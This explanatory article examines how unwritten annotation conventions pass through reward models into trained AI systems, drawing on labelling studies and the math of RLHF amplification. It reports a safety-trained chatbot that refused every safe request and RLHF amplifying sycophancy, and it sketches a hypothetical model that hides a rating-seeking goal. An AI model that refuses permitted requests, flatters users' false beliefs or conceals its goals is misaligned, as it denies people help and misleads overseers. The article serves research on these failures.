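# How undocumented annotation conventions become hidden objectives in trained AI systems

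## What is an annotation convention, and why is it often unwritten?

Many AI systems learn from human judgments. People called annotators label images, compare two answers from a chatbot or score an essay, and developers train a model to reproduce those judgments or to earn favourable ones. Annotators work from written guidelines, which leave many cases open. An annotation convention is a rule that annotators follow in deciding cases, whether or not anyone has written it down.

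OpenAI came across an unwritten annotation convention in its own ratings. Its researchers had asked annotators to rank possible answers to users who wrote about harming themselves, and some annotators favoured answers that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) points out that the number would not have helped users in other regions, and gives the case as an example of how underspecified instructions can leave annotators to fall back on their personal biases. The choice is sensible for an annotator with American users in mind, but someone who later opened the data would see only which answer ranked higher, not that the phone number was the reason.

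### How a rating reaches a model

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides annotation into labelling (such as drawing a box around each person in an image), evaluation (such as scoring an essay or picking the better of two AI answers) and production (such as writing a caption for a video). In labelling and evaluation, the annotator's judgment is the label. These judgments influence chatbots mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works roughly as follows.

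Developers start with a language model that has already learned to predict text and imitate sample answers. They collect several answers to a prompt and have an annotator judge them. In OpenAI's safety project, annotators gathered four answers per prompt and rated each from 1 to 7. Under the guidelines, a perfect refusal of a dangerous request received a 7, a long-winded refusal received less, and an answer with forbidden content received a 1. Developers use such ratings to build preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the one the annotator judged better.

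The developers then train a second model, the reward model, on the pairs. It takes an answer and outputs a number that predicts how much annotators would like it. In the standard setup, its training data include the texts and the annotators' verdicts, but not the annotators' reasons or the guidelines.

In the last step, the chatbot answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read these answers, because the reward model has replaced the annotators.

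In the hotline example, if enough pairs favour the answer with the American number, the reward model will predict the verdicts better by scoring such answers higher. The chatbot then gets a higher reward for offering that number, even to a user in Nairobi. Mu and colleagues describe this habit in the ratings at OpenAI but do not report that a model picked it up. They say that fixing such problems often means relabelling or collecting new data, which is slow and expensive. This was one of their reasons for having a language model check answers against explicit rules instead.

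### Private rules, shared rules, habits and slips

An auditor who compares a set of labels with the published guidelines may find labels that the guidelines do not explain. These labels may have several quite different causes.

A company may have written a rule down without publishing it. In late 2024 GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate answers from Google's chatbot Gemini, told raters to stop skipping prompts that called for specialist knowledge. They were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about their lack of expertise. According to Android Authority, the rule became public because the news site TechCrunch found out about it. The raters had the rule in writing, but for outsiders who had only the ratings it was an undocumented convention, meaning one that is missing from the records available to those who later use or audit the data or the model. If the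 scores are passed on without the raters' notes, those people can't tell a chemist's rating of a chemistry answer from a layperson's.

The rule may also have spread by word of mouth. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, describes Slack channels where contractors on OpenAI projects ask each other for advice. Many post an example and ask "Is this AI?", and according to one contractor the answer is usually yes. They are asking whether a colleague cheated by using a chatbot, so the posts are not direct evidence of how they rate ChatGPT's answers. But a working rule can form in such a channel when someone posts a hard case, others reply, and everyone who reads the thread picks up a precedent that isn't in the guidelines.

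Shared rules like these are hard to catch with the usual quality check, measuring whether annotators agree. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people with experience of annotation projects, warn against treating agreement as proof that labels are right. Annotators may agree because they all misread a concept or all follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way. A convention that everyone has adopted will therefore raise the agreement score.

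A single annotator's habit is easier to notice than a shared rule, at least when several people judge the same item, because it shows up as disagreement. Such a habit can follow a perverse rule. Cox spoke to a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and tried to sabotage the training by sometimes choosing the worst answer. The hotline case may have involved a shared rule or several separate habits that happened to coincide, since Mu and colleagues write of "some annotators" and do not say whether these people had talked to each other.

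Finally, annotators make slips, such as misclicking or misreading a long answer when tired. The contractor who sabotaged some ratings also admitted to choosing at random at other times, and random choices affect training much as slips do. Neither is related to anything in the answers, so both add noise without giving the model a rule to learn.

A labeling decision follows a convention if the annotator would decide a similar case the same way tomorrow, and for the same reason. Private rules, shared rules and personal habits all count as conventions, but slips do not. Nobody can tell from one label which of these produced it, and the remedy depends on which it was. Harvey and colleagues separate error from ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity as sources of trouble, because problems that look alike in the finished labels often need different repairs. For example,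 telling annotators to be more careful won't fix an instruction that has two readings.

### Why the rules stay unwritten

The simplest reason conventions go unwritten is that nobody can foresee every case. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts from companies and research institutes that work on automated driving. A testing expert at a carmaker said of unknown scenarios, "we cannot write explicit guidelines for them because they are unknown". A university researcher recalled doubts over whether a pedestrian on a scooter should count as relevant. An annotator who sees such a pedestrian still has to enter something, and that choice may become the convention for similar cases.

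The same thing happens with more ordinary material. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a summary of interviews with annotators, describes a task of labelling real clothing that a human being might wear. A doll's dress clearly does not qualify, but it is less clear whether clothes reflected in a mirror, a suit of armour or swimming fins do. In a common text task, annotators decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) lists points on which they can diverge when the instructions are thin, such as whether the two sentences refer to the same thing or the same time, and what to do when the second sentence is a question. Once somebody has noticed these gaps, clearer instructions can close them, which is not true of the unknown traffic scene.

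It takes work to notice what annotation instructions leave out. At OpenAI, the guidelines told annotators to collect "diverse" answers, and the researchers later had to explain what they meant by the word and give examples. Mu and colleagues write that good human data requires weekly audits of a sample of labels to find gaps in the instructions.

Where nobody does this, or where supervisors answer questions one at a time, the answers stay in chat threads and in people's heads. A quality expert at an annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues that the most striking gap in the process was the lack of a feedback loop, so that "mistakes get repeated". *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for a project on Chinese court decisions, forbids annotators from introducing personal rules as they work. Two people annotate each text without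 seeing the other's work. When they disagree about a core concept, the project lead or a legal expert decides, and the case goes into a file of difficult issues. This procedure records rulings that might otherwise stay private, but it at least doubles the annotation work.

Commercial annotators seldom describe such conditions. Much of the recent testimony comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, for which the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. A fact checker in Florida said instructions often seem "thrown together", with three or four revisions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions cause three quarters of all bad work. In the survey, 46% said that at least several times a week they get tasks they have not been adequately trained for. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to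 reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover the range of AI answers the raters saw every day. Someone in that position has a strong incentive to work out what the checkers want and do it, even if the guidelines don't mention it.

Constant revision has a similar effect. Slashdot's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* reproduces a passage from the Guardian, which spoke to ten current and former GlobalLogic employees. One complaint in the passage is that guidelines changed too fast to enforce consistently. Labels from the same month may then follow two versions of a rule, or whichever version each rater remembered.

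Time pressure pushes annotators towards shortcuts. Of the surveyed workers, 69% have to meet an estimated time per task, and more than half of those feel the estimate is often too short for accurate work. One former worker on the Outlier platform described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. A person who cannot check every claim in that time needs a quicker sign of quality, such as length, confident tone or tidy formatting. The surveyed workers did not say which signs they use, and they may not be aware of them.

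Sometimes the employer endorses the shortcut. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes leaked guidelines for Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, that in some cases let workers grade an answer from what they already knew or a quick web search: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One example in Google's training documents concerned doses of a blood pressure drug. In practice, this instruction lets an answer pass if it looks right to a non-specialist.

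Employers also often keep the work secret. They withhold the client's name and the purpose of the labels, and warn workers against talking about the job. One worker in the union survey complained that a non-disclosure agreement prevented them from describing the work on a CV. Outsiders know about current practice at OpenAI largely through leaks. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which draws on internal documents, reports that hundreds of contractors rate real ChatGPT conversations, in part to make the chatbot less sycophantic and less inclined to present itself as a person. Some rules are secret even within the workforce. Contractors who check other contractors' work have a written instruction not to tell them why they suspect AI use, since that would make it easier to hide.

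The union survey reached people through social media and worker networks, so workers with grievances may be overrepresented, and its sponsors campaign on workers' behalf. Cox's sources are few and anonymous. These accounts are still good evidence that annotators often decide cases without adequate written rules, but they provide much less evidence of which rules annotators use instead, and almost none of what any model learned from those rules.

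### Two senses of "hidden objective"

A hidden objective is an outcome that a trained system tends to bring about but that its developers did not state. People use the phrase for two things that need very different evidence.

In the weak sense, a hidden objective is a feature of the output that training rewards although nobody specified it. In OpenAI's safety project, after the first round of training on human safety ratings, the chatbot refused every safe request in the test set. It also had a "perfect" safety score, so a team that measured only safety would have missed the problem. Mu and colleagues traced the fault to a gap in their instructions. They had asked annotators for a diverse set of answers to each request, but had not said how often the set for a safe request should include a needless refusal for annotators to mark down. Only a third of those sets contained one. Across the safety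 data, examples of good refusals outnumbered examples of bad refusals by three to one, and the reward model scored a needless refusal of a safe request almost as highly as a helpful answer.

The safety ratings made up 1% of the reward model's data, which was enough to make the model refuse everything. The researchers repaired the data by hand, replacing one of the weaker answers to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50, and the next model no longer refused everything. The original problem didn't require any annotator to like refusals. It arose because the annotators, left to their own judgment, mostly did not include refusals among the answers to safe requests.

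In the strong sense, a hidden objective is a goal that the model pursues across situations and may not disclose. For example, a chatbot that had learned to seek high ratings from whoever scores it might give the hotline number when it expected American raters, omit it when it expected others, and deny that ratings influenced its answer. Showing that a model has such a goal would take much more evidence than a skewed reward. Researchers would have to show that the model pursues the same goal in settings unlike its training data, and rule out the possibility that several separate habits merely look like one goal.

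The refusing chatbot gives no reason to think this. It had learned that refusals score well, so it refused. Most evidence linking annotation conventions to trained models is of this weaker kind.

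## Does changing a labelling rule change what a model learns?

Changing a labelling rule does change what a model learns, at least in classification, where a model sorts pictures or texts into categories. Researchers can test this fairly cleanly by collecting labels for the same items under two rules, training the same kind of model on each set, and comparing the models. Few studies do this. Others change a rule and then measure how often annotators agree, or how well an already trained model scores on a new test, which is weaker evidence.

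Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and used models that are tiny by 2026 standards, so their effect sizes are not reliable estimates for current models. The tests from 2025 and 2026 are fewer and less direct.

### ImageNet: a different score from the same model

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into categories such as "goldfish" and "throne", and for years it was the standard test of image recognition. To build it, researchers gathered candidate pictures from image searches and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Several workers saw each picture and decided whether it belonged to a category, and the researchers kept the pictures that a convincing majority had picked.

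Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated this process to make a new test of 10,000 pictures. They called the share of workers who pick a picture its selection frequency. If eight of the ten workers who see a picture under "throne" pick it, its selection frequency is 0.8. The researchers told workers to pick a picture even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered, but to avoid drawings and paintings. They still had to decide how high a selection frequency a picture needed, which determines how many borderline pictures end up in the test. This requirement is a rule for using annotators' answers rather than one that annotators follow.

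Recht and colleagues tried three such rules on one pool of pictures from the photo site Flickr. When they took the ten most-picked pictures in each category, image-recognition models scored 2.1 percentage points higher on average than on the original test. When they took ten pictures per category with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the models scored 3.2 points lower. When they copied the original test's mix of high and low selection frequencies, the models scored 11.8 points lower. They had checked all three sets by hand and removed mislabelled pictures, so wrong labels don't explain the differences. The spread of about 14 points was larger than the gap between the best and worst of the more modern networks they tested.

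The 11.8-point drop was puzzling because copying the original mix should have made the new test about as hard as the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to chance. They compared the problem to matching two piles of coins. The coins in pile A always land heads, while the coins in pile B are fair. If someone flips each coin ten times and keeps only the pile B coins that landed heads every time, their results will match pile A's, but they will land heads only about half the time on the next ten flips.

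The Flickr pool, like pile B, contained many unclear pictures. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so some unclear ones got a high selection frequency by luck. The original ImageNet pictures had already passed a filter, so their high frequencies were more likely to be accurate. New pictures were therefore harder to recognise, on average, than old ones with the same measured frequency.

In a simplified model of the error by Engstrom and colleagues, *n* workers judge each picture, and two numbers, α and β, describe how true selection frequencies are spread in the Flickr pool. A share *n*/(*n* + α + β) of the "matched" test then has the same distribution of selection frequencies as ImageNet, and the remaining (α + β)/(*n* + α + β) has that of the unfiltered pool. With α and β both set to 2, as in the paper's illustration, ten workers per picture leave 29% of the test with the unfiltered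 pool's distribution. Forty workers would cut that share to 9%, and no finite number would remove it.

The researchers then had 40 workers judge each picture. In the 2019 measurements, the new pictures were slightly clearer than the old ones, with an average selection frequency of 73% against 71%. In the new measurements they were less clear, at 80.7% against 85.2%. After correcting for the remaining noise, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of the drop (give or take 1.5) remained unexplained. The correction means that the matched test contained more hard pictures than its makers had realised, but it does not invalidate the comparison of the three rules.

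Recht and colleagues took networks trained on the original ImageNet pictures and changed only the test. Their result shows that a selection rule can move a reported score by 14 points, but not what a network would have learned from training pictures chosen by a different rule.

### Asking for an opinion or imposing a rule

A labelling rule must change the labels before it can change a model. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways of writing guidelines. Descriptive guidelines invite annotators to give their own views, so the labels resemble a detailed opinion survey. Prescriptive guidelines set out one view and ask annotators to apply it, which suits a social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy. Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset makers choose neither. The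 resulting labels mix personal opinion with policy, so they can't serve as a record of either.

To illustrate the difference, the researchers had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Twenty answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another twenty used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The last twenty answered the same question about criteria with only a short definition of hate speech. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 with detailed guidelines, 0.20 for personal opinions and 0.15 with the short definition.

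The last figure matters most for undocumented conventions. A question about "the criteria" appears to impose a standard, but annotators who weren't given the details seem to have fallen back on their own views. A dataset built this way would come with an official definition, and a reader could easily assume that the labels follow it.

Even detailed guidelines leave some cases to annotators' judgment, and the finished data seldom show which ones. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they used for each item.

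In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) trained a model on their labels, which Röttger and colleagues did not do. The 2023 study is the cleanest test of the question.

The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal, and came with 2,000 pictures or comments to judge. One group of participants did not see the code and answered only factual questions about whether each feature was present. If a participant found any of the three, the researchers counted the item as a violation. Another group read the code and said directly whether the item broke it. Twenty people from each group judged every item.

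People who judged violations directly found fewer of them than the factual answers implied, although the two methods should logically give the same results. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, but between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. One possible reason is that the people answering factual questions did not know what their answers were for. To test this, the researchers gave another group that context, such as telling them the clothes were meant for an office or school. This group's labels still differed from the direct judgments.

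Balagopalan and colleagues observe that people judging violations gave the benefit of the doubt in close cases, perhaps because wrongly accusing someone seems worse than misdescribing a picture. The codes did not call for this leniency. It was an unwritten convention that many people applied without consulting one another.

The researchers then trained standard image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using the direct judgments as the correct answers. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate in all four settings and wrongly flagged more items as violations. The average loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. On the forum comments, moving to directly judged labels raised a small language model's accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model and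 keeping the factual labels raised it by only 2.1%. Results for the comments varied a good deal between training runs, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

Comparing accuracy alone would be slightly unfair, because one set of models was trained on the same kind of label that the test used. False alarms are a more informative measure. Both sets of models were trained on the same items, but the ones trained on factual labels raised more false alarms. A company that bought those labels to train a forum moderator, without knowing how annotators had been asked the question, would get a stricter moderator than its own rules required.

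### What counts as a cyclist?

Datasets for self-driving cars allow a test with labelling rules that are in actual use. Developers often combine several datasets to get enough pictures to train object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. Liao, Acuna and colleagues (2024) found in *Transferring Labels to Solve Annotation Mismatches Across Object Detection Datasets* that the datasets differ in what goes in a box.

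In the dataset from Waymo, the robotaxi company, a bicycle and its rider share one box labelled "cyclist", and parked bicycles get no box. In another dataset, nuImages, annotators boxed every visible bicycle. Cityscapes, a third dataset, has separate labels for the bicycle and the person on it. Waymo's box for a construction vehicle includes the hydraulic arm, while the nuImages box leaves it out. When a van hid half of a pedestrian, nuImages annotators had to estimate where the hidden half was, while Waymo's annotators boxed only the visible part.

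Other conflicts arise when software draws the boxes. In computer-generated street scenes, it marks distant or almost completely hidden objects that a human annotator would miss. Liao and colleagues warn that a detector trained on many such boxes may report objects that aren't there.

The researchers had annotators apply Waymo's rule for cyclists to 150 nuImages pictures, which mainly meant removing the boxes around bicycles parked on the sidewalk. The average number of boxes per picture fell from 1.42 to 0.14, a drop of about 90%.

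To see how this affects a detector, Liao and colleagues trained detectors on combined datasets, either leaving the added labels as they were or first using a program to convert them to the style of the dataset used for testing. The pictures were the same both times. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on whether a detector finds the right objects and how well its boxes fit. On Waymo's cyclists, conversion raised one detector's score from 22.2 to 25.1 and another's from 31.1 to 32.7. Across four combinations of datasets and three types of detector, the average gain was 1.88 points.

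The effect is modest, and adding data with conflicting labels was still much better than adding none. The same two detectors scored 19.3 and 23.6 when trained on the Waymo pictures alone. The conversion program had also learned from the target dataset, so it may have corrected ordinary mistakes along with differences in the rules. But the way the program works is more direct evidence that detectors absorb labelling rules. It relies on the fact that a network trained on boxes covering the rider and the bicycle together will propose boxes that cover both.

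A later paper, *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025), also converts labels from one driving dataset to the style of another and reports gains of up to 4.8 points over earlier techniques.

Most of these rules were written down somewhere, but a developer who merges the files without reading each project's instructions will see only the label "cyclist". The detector will then learn from contradictory examples of cyclists.

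### When the guidelines stay the same

Annotators can also change their conventions while the written definitions stay the same. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label AI-written dialogues for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch.

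The total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average only 65% of the labels for a technique were kept in the second round. Annotators applied the label "Liking" 25% less often and "Labeling" 46% more often. The researchers think annotators had moved from broad, intuitive categories to more specific ones. Someone who received only the final labels and the definitions could not tell that the boundaries between categories had shifted.

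Markiewicz and colleagues then trained two versions of a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, one on the early labels and one on the late labels. They tested both on dialogues from the middle of the project, scoring the overlap between the model's labels and the annotators' from 0 to 1. The version trained on early labels scored 0.268, and the version trained on late labels scored 0.275. The gap was wider, 0.521 against 0.536, when the researchers did no training and instead put 30 labelled examples into the prompt of a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

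They take the improvement as a sign that the annotators had become more competent, but the late labels may simply share more of the test's conventions. After the first round, the annotators attended a session that answered their questions, and they labelled the test dialogues after that session. A difference of 0.007 between models trained on fewer than 150 texts is also too small to be strong evidence for either explanation.

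Another recent experiment, *Instruction-Tuning LLMs for Event Extraction with Annotation Guidelines* (2025), kept the labels fixed and varied whether the model was told the rules. Researchers trained language models to find events in text, with or without guidelines in the input. With 2,000 training examples, the guidelines improved some scores by up to 30%. With 100 examples, the benefit depended on the dataset, and in one setup the models did slightly better without guidelines. The large gains at 2,000 examples suggest that the labels alone had not fully conveyed the rules, so a model trained on labels may learn only a rough version of the convention behind them.

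Guidelines can also help without any training. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), language models used as annotators did substantially better on every dataset when their prompt included the human guidelines. This result is about following instructions, so it doesn't show what a model learns from labels.

### Habits of the people who write the examples

In some projects, annotators write the training examples themselves, such as questions for a reading test. Their conventions then affect the model's input as well as which answers count as correct.

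Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 language benchmarks whose makers had given annotators sample questions. On average, 73% of a benchmark's samples shared one simple word pattern, and about 61% of the questions annotators then wrote followed it. For Quoref, which tests whether a model can track what a phrase refers to, about 36% of the samples asked "What is the name" of something, as did about 59% of the questions annotators wrote, although nobody had told them to ask for names. When the researchers had people write questions for two of the benchmarks without seeing any samples, the dominant pattern became much rarer, which is good evidence that the samples had caused it.

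Parmar and colleagues then trained models on seven of the benchmarks, using either the full training data or only the questions that followed the pattern. The smaller models scored almost the same either way on test questions that followed the pattern, averaging 56.4 and 55.9 out of 100. On the other questions, they averaged 52.4 after full training and 42.2 after training only on questions that followed the pattern. The larger size of the full training data probably doesn't explain this gap, because more data should have helped on both kinds of question.

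Most of that ten-point loss comes from one benchmark, DROP, which tests arithmetic on facts in a passage and has many questions like "How many yards". A model trained only on such questions scored 31.8 on the rest of the test, against 78.9 after full training. The researchers tried two model sizes on six benchmarks. After training on the pattern alone, the gap between questions that fit the pattern and questions that didn't was about 9 points for the smaller model and 4 for the larger. Real training data are rarely as uniform as the pattern-only sets, so the loss in practice is probably smaller.

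A model can also pick up the habits of individual annotators. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets in which a few people had written a large share of the examples. They used BERT, an early language model from Google. When they added a code to each example identifying the annotator who wrote it, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. Accuracy also rose on the other two datasets, although the gain on one, CommonsenseQA, could have been chance.

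BERT could often tell from the text alone which annotator had written an example. On CommonsenseQA, its scores for recognising the five most productive annotators ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. This only shows that annotators leave traces in what they write, and a model trained to answer the questions might ignore them.

Geva and colleagues tested the model on questions from annotators whose work it had not seen in training. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of questions, for all five groups of annotators. The other datasets gave mixed results. To check whether some annotators just write harder questions, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of one annotator's questions into the training data, while keeping the amount of training data constant. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that annotator's remaining questions rose by 10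 to 20 points. If the questions had just been hard, training on a small sample of them should not have helped so much.

The same step made little difference on MNLI, a dataset of more than 400,000 sentence pairs produced by 380 people. OpenBookQA has fewer than 5,500 questions, and one person wrote 24% of them. A model evidently learns one annotator's habits more easily when that person supplies much of a small dataset. The researchers did not identify which habits the model was using.

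### Changed models and changed scores

Balagopalan and colleagues give the best evidence that a labelling rule changed a trained model, because they kept the items and the type of network fixed. Liao and colleagues support the conclusion with rules from real datasets, though their conversion program may have altered more than the rules. The models trained by Markiewicz and colleagues differ too little to add much evidence.

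Parmar et al. and Geva et al. also trained new models, but they varied which examples went into training. Their results support a slightly different claim, that models absorb the habits of the people who write training data. The ImageNet replication showed only that a rule changed a score, and the hate speech experiment showed only that guidelines changed the labels.

All the trained models in these studies learned to reproduce labels or answers that people had supplied. None was trained to generate its own answers and score highly on a reward model, as chatbots are in RLHF.

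## How does a rating habit become something a model pursues?

In RLHF, the reward model gives slightly higher scores to answers that fit a rating habit. Training a language model to score well can then make such answers far more common than the size of the habit would suggest. Two standard formulas, one for each step, show how.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to the outcomes of contests. Call two answers to the same prompt *a* and *b*, and their scores *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*). The probability that an annotator prefers *a* is then

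P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

where exp(*z*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *z*. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as *a* pulls ahead. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Turned round, the formula says that the difference in scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, log(P / (1 − P)). Developers adjust the reward model until its scores make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

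Suppose one annotator in five always picks an answer with a bulleted list over one without, and the other four choose at random. When exactly one of the two answers has a list, it wins 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time. The odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and log 1.5 is about 0.405. An ideal reward model will therefore score an answer 0.405 higher for having a list, and no one could tell from that number that most annotators were indifferent.

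### From scores to behaviour

Developers then train the chatbot to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The penalty keeps the chatbot close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the problem, training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and it is zero if they haven't moved. The number β, which has nothing to do with the β in the ImageNet example, sets the price of drifting. The best possible model under this rule is

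π\*(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

Here π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the starting model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, π\*(*y*|*x*) is the same probability after ideal training, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward. *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/β) and then rescales. A small β means a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, so differences in reward change the probabilities more.

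The list example shows where the exponential comes from. Let *p* be the share of the starting model's answers that contain a list, *q* the share after training, and *g* the reward gap of 0.405. If nothing else affects the reward, training maximises

*q* × *g* − β × [*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))]

The first term is the extra reward from lists, and the bracket is the divergence. At the maximum, a small change in *q* makes no difference, which gives

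*q*/(1 − *q*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × exp(*g*/β)

So training multiplies the odds that an answer contains a list by exp(*g*/β), which here is 1.5 to the power 1/β. If 10% of the starting model's answers contain lists, the results are as follows.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with a list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 14.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 45.8% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 86.5% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.7% |

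At β = 0.1, a preference for lists that one annotator in five held shows up in more than four answers out of five. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. On this view, training at β = 0.1 in effect counts the same weak evidence for lists ten times.

Leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), developed by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs. It has the same optimum as training with a separate reward model, but the reward is implicit in the chatbot's probabilities.

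### Where the example is too simple

The percentages in the table are for training that reaches the optimum. In practice, developers have a limited number of comparisons and limited computing time, so the real shift may be smaller or otherwise different.

The example also assumes that the reward for a list adds to the reward for everything else. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, split a reward into parts this way by assuming that the rewarded behaviours are statistically independent. But the rewards may not add when a minority of annotators always favours lists. Suppose the four annotators who are indifferent to lists pick the more accurate answer 90% of the time, while the fifth does so only when both answers have a list or neither does. Between two answers that differ only in accuracy, the more accurate one wins 90% of the time, which corresponds to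 a reward gap of log 9. If the rewards simply added, an inaccurate answer with a list would beat an accurate one without it 14% of the time. It actually wins 28% of the time, because the fifth annotator always votes for it.

No set of scores fits all these comparisons at once. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry training then finds the closest fit it can, measured by the same kind of divergence as the drift penalty. The reward for a list becomes a compromise that is wrong in some comparisons.

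Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a version of the result that does not need rewards to add. In the notation used here, the share of answers with a feature changes by

*p*(1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

where *m*₁ is the average of exp(*r*/β) over the starting model's answers with the feature, and *m*₀ is the same average over those without it. The feature spreads if *m*₁ is larger. Under weak training pressure this comes down to which group has the higher average reward. Under strong pressure, a few answers with extremely high rewards can dominate the average, so a feature that usually scores badly may still spread.

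Counting wins can mislead for a similar reason. Suppose answers with a list have a 60% chance of winning in nine comparisons out of ten, but only a 1% chance in the tenth, where the rival answer is superb. They win 54% of the time overall. But their average reward is lower than their rivals', because once win rates are converted to log-odds, the one lopsided comparison outweighs the nine close ones.

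Shapira and colleagues tested the second half of the chain on sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each of many factual questions containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers produced more agreement on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less where it favoured correction. This is good evidence that a reward gap predicts which way behaviour will move, but the experiment began with finished reward models and did not trace the gaps back to particular annotators.

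### A committed minority or a lean that everyone shares

Suppose instead that each annotator picks the list 60% of the time. Lists again win 60% of comparisons, the gap is again 0.405, and training produces the same model. Someone who has the labels but no record of who gave each one cannot tell the two groups apart.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a general version of this. It describes a comparison by the annotators' average lean, how much annotators lastingly differ from one another, and how often they would have declined to choose if allowed. Anonymous either-or labels determine the average lean but are consistent with a wide range of values for the other two. The same 60% could even arise if 60% of annotators always chose lists and 40% always rejected them.

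Asking the same people twice would help distinguish the two cases. If everyone has the same slight lean, one person's two answers to a repeated comparison will differ 48% of the time, as often as answers from two different people. With the committed fifth, one person's answers will differ only 40% of the time, while answers from different people will still differ 48% of the time. The paper's formula measures lasting disagreement as twice the gap between these rates. The calculation assumes that annotators judge afresh the second time. If they remember and repeat their first answers, they will look more committed than they are.

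A "no preference" button is of limited use because the totals look the same whether four in five annotators always press it or every annotator presses it four times out of five. Relatedly, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, without information about the annotators, a broad family of standard statistical methods cannot reliably estimate how much annotators' rewards vary.

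A project lead can address one annotator's preference for lists by talking to that person, but a preference shared by the whole workforce probably comes from the guidelines, the interface or working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions could push many annotators' ratings in the same direction, and that training could carry the bias into a model. The paper presents this as plausible but does not show that it has happened.

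### What annotators reward and what they meant

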